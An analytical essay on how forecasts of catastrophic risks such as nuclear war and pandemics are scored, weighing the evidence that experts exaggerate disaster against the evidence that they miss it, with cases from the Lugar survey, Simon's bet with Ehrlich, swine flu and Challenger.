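# How well experts and forecasters judge catastrophic risks, and whether training in risk assessment helps

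## How forecasts of rare disasters are made and scored

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a very large scale and that has few or no precedents. Nuclear war is the standard example, and the loss of human control over advanced AI is a newer one. Experts have estimated the probability of such events for decades, and enough time has passed to compare many of their estimates with what happened. This makes it possible to examine how good the estimates were and whether training in probability or in methods of risk assessment improves them.

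People who have looked at the forecasting record draw four different lessons. Some think experts exaggerate disaster. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that war, overpopulation, pollution and warming have each been expected to end civilisation, and none has. Others think experts miss disaster, giving little or no chance to shocks that then happen. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody should base policy on such forecasts, at least for human extinction from AI. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a position they call "Moderate Meliorism", which holds that foresight is fallible and patchy but people can improve it.

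Exaggeration produces false alarms, which are warnings of harm that would not have occurred even without preventive action. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning was not a false alarm, so false alarms are harder to count than they seem. The opposite error is a miss, a disaster that forecasters gave little or no chance of happening.

### What goes into a forecast

A forecast here means a stated probability that a definite event will happen by a definite date. Much expert commentary is too vague to meet this definition, so nobody can mark it right or wrong afterwards. At a conference panel in June 2026, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

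Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. To calculate one, they must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which they compare the new one, and this choice can be difficult. A car insurer can use the drivers of one city, and Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that choosing different data might shift the estimate by 20% or so. In world politics, the choice can shift the estimate tenfold. Tetlock and colleagues drew on questions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and the list included only candidates with some plausible route to a bomb. In five of the 42 questions, the country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If the list had included all 200 or so of the world's states both times, the same five cases would have given an equally correct base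 rate of just over 1%. The philosopher Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that some version of this difficulty affects every main interpretation of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of personal belief.

Good forecasters differ from bad ones in calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of many events, about one in ten should happen. Resolution is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who answers every question with the correct base rate has perfect calibration but no resolution. A forecaster can also have resolution but poor calibration. Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Rain fell more often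 when the stated probability was higher, but it fell on only half the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more.

Much of the evidence compares domain experts with superforecasters. A domain expert works professionally in the field being forecast, such as a virologist or an arms-control analyst. A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers have picked for proven accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament, with 169 participants, in which both groups forecast long-term risks to humanity. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that looked a year ahead or less. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that those questions usually came with a history of similar events and a chance to correct course, both of which catastrophic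 risks lack.

### Two ways of keeping score

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried that forecasters would study the marking scheme instead of the weather. The score that now bears his name is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (His original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale.) It cures the problem he had in mind. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *f*, the average score works out as

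(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *q*, so reporting a number above or below *q* can only worsen the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, under such a score, no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

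The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so −ln *f* if the event occurs and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not. Again lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster 1% and another gives it 10%:

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no disaster | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, disaster | 0.98 | 0.81 |
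| Log score, no disaster | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Log score, disaster | 4.61 | 2.30 |

If the disaster doesn't happen, both forecasters do well on either measure, and the lower forecast does slightly better. If it does happen, their Brier scores are fairly close, but the first forecaster's log score is twice the second's. This difference between the measures grows as the forecasts get lower. When a disaster happens, a forecast of one in a thousand gets a Brier score of 0.998 and a forecast of one in a million gets 0.999998, which are practically the same, but their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. A forecast of zero would get an infinite log score, while the Brier score can never exceed 1.

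This happens because the Brier score depends on the absolute gaps between probabilities, while the log score depends on their ratios. If a type of disaster happens 5% of the time, the 1% forecaster does better on the Brier score because 1% is four percentage points off and 10% is five. The 10% forecaster does better on the log score because 10% is off by a factor of two and 1% by a factor of five. Which forecaster is better depends on which kind of error matters more.

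Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score* (2004), thought the Brier score gets such cases wrong. He took an event that happens one time in ten and compared a constant forecast of 0% with a constant forecast of 25%. The 0% forecast scores better, averaging 0.1 against 0.1125 (lower is better), although it rules out something that happens regularly. By the formula above, a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than double the true probability. Serafini and colleagues use a true probability of 0.1%, roughly what one model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in Italy in the days before one struck. A seismologist who said 0.3% would score worse, on average, than one who said 0%. Serafini and colleagues advise choosing a score that suits the forecast's purpose, and they lean towards the log score for alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

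Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure, but they also recommend the log score for anyone who wants forecasters to avoid missing cataclysms, since society shares that aversion. With the log score, one surprise can outweigh a long record of good forecasts, and analysts have to adjust forecasts of zero, which would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened. In their own data, whose probability scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, 65% of all answers were zero. They reset each of those to 1% before taking logs, so no forecaster could lose more than 4.61 on any question, even one who had considered the event almost impossible.

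Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the heavy penalty for low forecasts pushes an unsure forecaster to the top of the range. That seems only partly right. Under any proper score, the best forecast is the average of the probabilities the forecaster thinks possible, so someone torn equally between 0.1% and 10% should say about 5%. That is half the top figure and about 50 times the bottom one, but it is also what the forecaster believes.

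### Quiet years and long horizons

If the 1% and 10% in the table are annual risks, ten years without the disaster would only mildly favour the lower estimate. The chance of ten such years is 0.99^10, or about 90%, if the annual risk is 1%, and 0.90^10, or about 35%, if it is 10%. The ratio is about 2.6 to 1, so someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 72%. A disaster in the eleventh year would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, which would more than cancel the evidence from the first ten years.

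Smaller risks are much harder to tell apart. A little over 30 years without a disaster would favour an annual risk of 1% over one of 10% by 20 to 1. Favouring 0.1% over 1% by the same margin would take about 330 years.

Medical researchers face this problem when a feared side effect never appears in a drug trial. They use a "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* sets out: if none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30, so a decade is too short for it. An exact calculation shows that ten years without an event exclude only annual risks above roughly 26% at the same confidence level. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and treating those 81 years as separate trials with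 a constant risk gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year.

An annual risk of 3.7% may not sound alarming, but it adds up. The chance of at least one event in *T* years, when each year carries the same independent risk *p*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance of getting through every year without one. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without a disaster is 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 98%.

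Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistaken shortcuts for estimating risk over many years. One is to add the yearly risks, which turns 1% a year into certainty over a century. The error is small over short periods (ten years at 1% a year gives 9.6%, not 10%) but grows with the yearly risk and the length of the period. The other is to average the yearly risks, which leaves the risk for the whole century at 1%. Averaging is the larger mistake in this example, and underestimation also seems to be the more common error. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) summarises research showing that people underestimate accumulating risks on average, though this may reflect a mix of many people who guess far too low and others who guess slightly too high.

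The formula can also convert the risk over a long period into an annual risk, which helps when comparing forecasts that cover different periods. A 10% risk over a century is only about 0.1% a year, so two experts who seem to disagree sharply may just be thinking of different periods. The formula's assumptions are questionable, though, because real risks rise and fall, and a bad year often makes the next one worse.

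### Why one outcome settles so little

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A forecast of 30%, for example, is compatible with the event happening or not happening. An outcome can still be evidence for one forecast over another, as the disaster in the eleventh year was, though it cannot settle which is better. The Cosmos Institute therefore goes a little too far in its criticism of "P(doom)", slang for someone's probability that AI will wipe out humanity, when it concludes that such a number cannot be wrong about the world because either outcome is compatible with it.

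Tetlock and colleagues write that forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score because history runs only once. Nobody will ever know, they say, whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. If a weather forecaster says 10% on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, and if it rains on forty, the forecaster is poorly calibrated. Pooling forecasts this way works far less well for rare events. If a hundred independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none will happen, and a forecaster who said 0% every time will then look perfect. Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a 0.1% chance and the other a third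 of that. The first implies ten cells with earthquakes and the second about three. They found that any count from two to twelve would leave the comparison undecided, including the ten expected under the first forecast.

Forecasters who exaggerate very small risks are even harder to catch, whereas a missed disaster is obvious the day it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough for the log score, but that is still too many to be practical.

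The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 with known outcomes. Those 38 concern short-term developments in areas such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. None of them could directly test a forecast of human extinction, so using them to judge such forecasts requires assuming that skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about extinction.

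## The view that experts exaggerate disaster

The economist Julian Simon, the political scientist John Mueller and Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay, each argue that people who warn of catastrophe tend to exaggerate it. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but experts have warned that many smaller disasters would happen by dates that have now passed, and a good number never did.

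In *Resources, Population, Environment* (1980), Simon complained that "false bad news" about population and resources was widely published. He wrote that the supply of farmland was growing and raw materials were getting less scarce. In *Resources and Population* (1996), he explained why he expected such trends to last. He argued that a growing population pushes up the price of a resource, that people respond to the high price by looking for new supplies and substitutes, and that what they find leaves everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. He had a standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, and his opponent could choose the trend, the country and the year.

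Mueller (2005) collects failed Cold War warnings about foreign threats in *Simplicity and Spook*. In 1960 the CIA projected that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of America's by 2000. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years unless governments restricted them. John F. Kennedy thought ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, but only five did at the end of that year. Mueller thinks that terrorism experts repeat the mistake by assuming that anyone who wants a terrible weapon can build and use one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had some 300 scientists and perhaps a billion dollars. It tried at least nine times to spread germs, and nobody noticed. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 12 people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

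In Palladium, Landau-Taylor describes a cycle that starts when someone makes a careful argument that a technology could in principle destroy civilisation. Others then argue, on weaker grounds, that it will do so within a decade or two, and journalists and activists drop the caveats. The most careful writers describe only scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. After 20 or 30 years the public loses interest, without anyone admitting a mistake. Landau-Taylor dates the first such fear to the years after the First World War, when the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation.

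It's hard to call Baldwin's warning a false alarm, though, because he overstated the scale of a disaster that did happen. The war came, bombers burned whole cities, and about 7% of Europe's people died. Mueller adds that this exaggeration helped keep people from seeing the war coming, because those who assumed that another war would annihilate humanity concluded that Hitler could not be willing to risk one.

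Both writers also chose their examples in a way that favours their conclusion. Mueller went further in a 2015 address published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), saying that every foreign-policy threat accepted as significant in recent decades had been exaggerated. But even if experts underrated threats as often as they overrated them, a list of famous fears would consist mostly of exaggerations, because overrated threats are more likely to become famous. The examples show that eminent people have been badly wrong, but not how often, or whether they err more in one direction. Scored forecasts are a fairer test, and those of political scientists do lean towards pessimism.

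### Why alarm might pay

People who dread nuclear war are more likely than others to spend a career studying it, so surveys of specialists over-represent people who were already worried. Alarm can also attract money and readers. Simon thought research funds favoured scholars who reported bad news, and Landau-Taylor writes that there is a huge audience for treating fairly large problems as the end of the world. A false alarm may also do little damage to its author's career. The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass famine for the 1970s, and in 1990 he received both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology.

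Some evidence goes against this view. David Sencer, who ran the US Center for Disease Control, lost his job after he pressed for mass vaccination against a flu epidemic that never arrived. A Cato Institute essay on counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 concludes that politicians and "risk entrepreneurs" mostly responded to public fear and did little to create it. Experts can also have incentives to understate danger. Some industries have recruited reputable scientists to deny that their products are dangerous, and a regulator who admits to a hazard then has to do something about it. These incentives differ from field to field, and nobody can infer the size of an expert's error from them.

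### What 85 security experts expected in 2005

The best-known set of numbers on the pessimistic side comes from Richard Lugar, a Republican who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. They included a former defence secretary, a former head of the CIA and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, gives their average estimates for four kinds of attack:

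| Type of attack | Mean, 5 years | Median, 5 years | Mean, 10 years | Median, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The means are mostly higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. Nine of the 82 who answered the five-year nuclear question said 50% or more, and those nine account for at least a third of the mean. Four people thought a nuclear attack within ten years was certain, and without them the ten-year mean would have been about 25% instead of 29.2%. The typical expert in the group gave a ten-year estimate well below that mean.

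In his summary, Lugar put the combined risk of some attack with a weapon of mass destruction at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten, a more dramatic number that newspapers could quote. He didn't ask the experts for these totals or explain how he reached them, and he warned that the four risks can't simply be compounded because they are not independent. His totals are still close to what compounding gives. If the risks were independent, the ten-year medians would imply that the chance of escaping all four kinds of attack is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one. The five-year medians give 48%. If the risks overlapped completely, the ten-year total would be only 40%, the figure for a dirty bomb alone.

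The dirty bomb also accounts for much of the combined figure. Without it, the ten-year total falls from 70% to about 46%. A dirty bomb only scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, and Mueller argues that it might raise radiation in a small area by about a quarter, so that people could calmly walk away. Counting it together with a nuclear explosion wrongly makes 70% sound like the chance of a catastrophe.

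By the time the ten years ended in early 2015, nobody had attacked with a nuclear weapon, killed large numbers of people with germs or contaminated a major part of a city with a dirty bomb. It is harder to say whether the chemical attack Lugar asked about had happened. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and killed several hundred people by the lowest estimates and 1,429 by the US government's count. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government. Lugar had asked about a "major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", and an attack by a state's own army probably isn't terrorism in the sense he meant. But in his summary he left out the word "terrorist" and described an attack on a city or other target anywhere in the world. By that wording, the event did happen, and he had put its probability at up to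 70%.

Whether or not Syria is counted, the result is little evidence against the typical expert's estimates. The four ten-year medians add up to 0.95, so someone who believed them should have expected about one of the four kinds of attack. One occurred if Syria is counted. If it isn't, none did, and the medians imply a one-in-three chance of that outcome if the risks were independent. Only the few experts who had answered 100% were plainly wrong.

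The experts did much worse when Lugar asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a question that critics of the survey rarely mention. The only plausible addition since then is North Korea, which announced that it had them in February 2005 and tested one in 2006. Most of the five-year answers were one or two, which fits quite well. For ten years the median answer was four, and only eight of 77 people said fewer than two. For twenty years the median was six, and only three of 63 said fewer than two. Nearly the whole group exaggerated how far nuclear weapons would spread over these longer periods, as Kennedy had four decades earlier.

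The survey also somewhat supports the idea that worried people end up in the field. Of the 84 who answered a question about spending, 66 thought their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Lugar had co-written the 1991 law that paid to secure Soviet weapons, and 27 of the 85 named that programme or one of its aims as the top priority. He acknowledged that he had picked experts whose opinions he respected and that the survey was not a scientific poll.

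Another poll from the period looks worse for the experts but is harder to interpret. The Cato Institute's *John Mueller was right and everyone else was wrong* reports that 79% of leading terrorism experts asked in 2006 thought another major attack in the United States by the end of 2011 was likely or certain. Mueller called this a 79% error rate, but the poll covers a single outcome that most of the group got wrong, and those who answered "likely" allowed for a fair chance of no attack.

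### From 20% a year to 5% by 2045

Some individual forecasts were far more alarming than Lugar's medians. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, told Congress that terrorists had "maybe" a 20% chance each year of setting off a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, though he added that it could be 10%. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis points out in a blog post, Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), that 20% a year comes to nearly 90% over ten years. Lewis would have put the annual risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure, because the material for a bomb is so hard to get. Mueller, in a passage that Econlib (2011) reprinted, contrasts Garwin's forecast with the contents of an al-Qaeda computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001, which indicated that the group had budgeted some $2,000 to $4,000 for research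 on weapons of mass destruction.

Lewis compares Garwin's number with a calculation by Matthew Bunn, who studied nuclear theft. Bunn assumed that two terrorist groups were capable of a nuclear attack and that each had a 30% chance per year of trying to get a bomb or the material for one. A group might steal it with or without inside help, buy it on the black market or persuade a state to hand it over. Averaging over these routes, weighted by how likely the group was to choose each, Bunn estimated a 20% chance of getting the bomb or material. He put the chance that the group could then produce a working weapon at 40%, and the chance that it could deliver and detonate that weapon at 70%. Multiplying these three figures gives a 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear attack. With two groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt, the annual risk is a little over 3%, or nearly 30%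 over a decade.

Each input is Bunn's judgement, and halving any of the later ones halves the result. But critics can see where they disagree with Bunn, whereas Garwin's bare 20% gives them no inputs to check. Someone who agrees with Mueller that terrorists are less capable than experts suppose can lower the 40%.

The absence of an attack since 2007 is evidence against Garwin's estimate. At 20% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack was about 1.4%. At his lower figure of 10% it was 13.5%, and at Bunn's 3% it was 56%. The record therefore favours 3% over 20% by nearly 40 to one, even though Bunn's figure covers the whole world and Garwin's only Western cities. It doesn't show whether 3% was too high, because the chance of no attack at Lewis's 2% was 68%, which is not much different from 56%.

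More recent estimates are lower, though for a much worse event. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median specialist said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Williams and colleagues convert Lugar's ten-year median to 2.2% a year, but his question covered a single nuclear explosion of any size, so the difference doesn't show that experts had become less worried.

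The survey also suggests that specialists, though more worried than superforecasters, are no more worried than the public. Members of the American public who took a shorter version gave a median of 10%, twice the specialists' figure. In a 1997 survey, nuclear experts gave a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and non-experts gave 30%, though there were only 11 experts and 23 non-experts.

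If no catastrophe occurs by 2045, that will favour the superforecasters' estimates over the specialists' by only 1.04 to one. The answers to the supporting questions will provide stronger evidence, and sooner. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then. For violent conflict between Russia and NATO, the specialists gave a 5% chance and the superforecasters 1.8%.

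### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), the standard example of a failed prophecy, opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade. Since 1968, the world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food per person has increased.

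Defenders of failed warnings often say that the warning prompted the action that prevented the disaster, and they are partly right. Governments and foundations spread new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice partly because they feared famine. But Ehrlich can't use this defence, because he had written that the deaths would come despite any crash programme.

In 1980 Simon challenged pessimists to bet on the price of any raw material. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by some 800 million in those ten years, but the metals lost well over half their real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

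Simon won partly because the timing was lucky. Commodity prices were high in 1980 after the booms of the 1970s, and a deep recession soon brought them down. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The outcome of a bet on five metals over ten years depends mostly on where the decade falls in the commodity cycle.

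The evidence favors Simon more over longer periods. Pooley and Tupy (2018) followed 50 commodities from 1980 to 2017 and found that their prices fell by 64.7% relative to average hourly income. This is a better test of whether a growing population makes resources harder to afford, but it still starts in 1980, when prices were high. It also measures prices against income, so a metal whose price only keeps pace with inflation counts as cheaper if incomes rise faster than inflation.

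Neither test covers everything Ehrlich worried about. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined because he was willing to bet on human welfare but not on the physical state of the planet. Temperature and carbon dioxide both kept rising. Simon was right about famine and broadly right about the long-run cost of raw materials, but that record is weak evidence about the harms he refused to bet on.

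### How many alarms were false

Lists of failed prophecies leave out the warnings that came true. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to check whether the alarms on such lists were really false. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting against a nonexistent danger. Many came from a few books by critics of environmental and health rules. They compared each case with the current scientific evidence, starting with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published the first results in 2007 in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner retold them in 2013 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency.

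They confirmed only four of the 88. In 1971 the US government urged farmers to plant extra maize against a blight that did little damage that year. It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. It delayed food irradiation for years after the evidence showed that irradiated food was safe to eat. The fourth case was swine flu in 1976.

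The table at the end of the chapter lists 28 of the other cases as real risks, including acid rain and ozone depletion, and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases no regulator had acted, in seven the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six the problem was a trade-off between two dangers. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The count is low largely because their definition is strict. A case qualified only if a regulator had taken action and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the feared harm did not exist. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine failed the first condition because health agencies had never stopped recommending the vaccine, so it counts as an "unregulated alarm". Most people would call it a false alarm, as large studies found no link with autism, and it led some British parents to refuse the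 vaccine. Mobile phones failed the second condition because nobody yet had good evidence on more than ten years of use. A 2024 review for the WHO found no link with brain cancer, so that case now looks much more like a false alarm.

If all the undecided and unregulated cases turned out to be harmless, the count would rise from four to 47, just over half of all cases. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the count depends on the way those cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner's definition suits their question, which was whether regulators overreact. A count meant to test whether experts give too many warnings should also include false warnings that regulators didn't act on.

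Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of the review but argued that its criteria counted uncertain risks as real. For example, the review treated cautious upper-limit assumptions as true values, and took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin in it was dangerous. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that opposed much environmental regulation, objected on the Cambridge Network website that "high confidence" was the reviewers' subjective judgement, and that an alarm could avoid being labelled a false positive simply because no government had acted on it.

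Cox's criticism applies to the 28 risks classed as real, so even the claim that a third were real is uncertain.

All 88 cases are warnings that someone had already called false, and most concern chemicals, foods and medicines. They can't be used to estimate what share of all warnings are false, let alone what share of warnings about catastrophe are.

Swine flu is the confirmed case of exaggeration that comes closest to a catastrophe. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists knew of no new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic. President Ford's advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. A member of an earlier expert committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of danger,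 but the idea got little discussion. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated by December, when the government stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By then there were 107 known cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

Vaccination can't explain why the epidemic never came, because only a fifth of Americans got the vaccine and the virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. The warning was false, but preparing may still have been sensible given what people knew in March.

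### When the warning may have worked

Researchers can't make the same comparison between places that acted and places that didn't for the ozone layer, because everyone shares it. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut the gases in 1987. In a simulation NASA scientists published in 2009, continued growth in the use of these gases destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The case for prevention is strong here because scientists had measured the damage and understood the chemistry before governments acted.

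Palladium lists the replacement of these gases among the problems that industry proved able to solve, along with smog and dirty rivers, and notes that most wealthy countries made such clean-ups compulsory in the 1970s. If governments forced the change because people were alarmed, the absence of the predicted pollution is poor evidence that the alarm was false. When someone raised this point with Simon, he answered that people who warn of real trouble do help, but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings do more good than harm.

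The "millennium bug" is more disputed. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, the world spent $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late, spent much less and had no more trouble than Britain or the United States. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old linked systems and bought software that American and British firms had already repaired.

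The Y2K bug was a real problem, but some experts seem to have exaggerated it. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield that missed the bug gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome, and repairs probably prevented many similar errors. The experience of those who started repairs late counts against the forecasts of general collapse.

### Worst cases and upper limits

Some projections that are famous as failed forecasts described only what would happen under certain conditions. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that, without further intervention or a change in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases of Ebola by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. In a second scenario, 70% of patients were in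 treatment centres or otherwise isolated by late December, and the epidemic was almost over by 20 January.

Foreign help does not account for the whole difference. New cases in Liberia were falling before most of the foreign-built centres opened, and most of those that the US military built never treated an Ebola patient. Liberians had already begun to change how they buried the dead and cared for the sick. The projection estimated what would happen without more help or such changes in behaviour, so it was not wrong. But people rarely carry on as normal while their neighbours die of Ebola, so 1.4 million was never a likely number. Anyone who read it as a prediction was bound to think the experts had exaggerated.

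The US government's *Global 2000* report of 1980 included a similar condition, predicting a more crowded and polluted world "if present trends continue". Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn called it "dead wrong", according to the University of Oregon's notes on their introduction to *The Resourceful Earth* (1984). Stating such a condition is honest, but it makes a forecast very hard to score, since trends seldom continue unchanged. A forecaster who wants to be held to account must also say how likely the condition is.

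In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Millions had eaten such beef, and nobody knew how long the disease took to appear. In 2000 a group of epidemiologists estimated in *Nature* that the eventual number of cases could be anywhere from 63 to 136,000. Headlines tended to use the larger number. Britain has recorded 178 deaths, which is near the bottom of the range.

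The estimate has been correct so far, with the outcome close to the bottom of the range. But it was almost useless as a guide, because the top of the range was more than 2,000 times the bottom. The upper limit of 136,000 was the highest toll that the evidence did not rule out, and the epidemiologists did not present it as the likely one. Hansen and Tickner list the disease as undecided, and there is still some reason to do so, because a 2013 study of stored appendix tissue found signs of the infectious protein in about one in 2,000 Britons, nearly all of whom have never fallen ill.

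## The view that experts miss disaster

Other critics think experts underestimate the risk of disaster, because they judge from the disaster-free periods they have seen and leave out causes they have not imagined. The best-known of these critics studied accidents and did not score forecasts.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the most general version of the argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor held too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow expected such accidents wherever the parts of a system can affect each other in hidden ways and a failure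 spreads too fast to stop. Extra safety devices may not help much, since they add more parts that can interact. If he is right, any list of the ways a plant can fail is incomplete, and a probability calculated from it will be too low unless the engineers overestimated the likelihood of the causes they listed.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986 after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights. Each time they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made the next decision easier, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". The shuttle programme's 24 earlier successes were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed, because at 95% confidence they rule out only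 a risk above about 12% per flight.

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before the September 2001 attacks, and R. P. Eddy collected ignored warnings in their 2017 book, *Warnings*. In one case, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a Japanese government panel in 2009 that a tsunami in the year 869 had been far larger than anything the Fukushima nuclear plant was ready for. The plant's owner did not raise its defences in time, and in March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. Clarke and Eddy think officials discount a danger that nobody alive has seen, even when the evidence for it is good.

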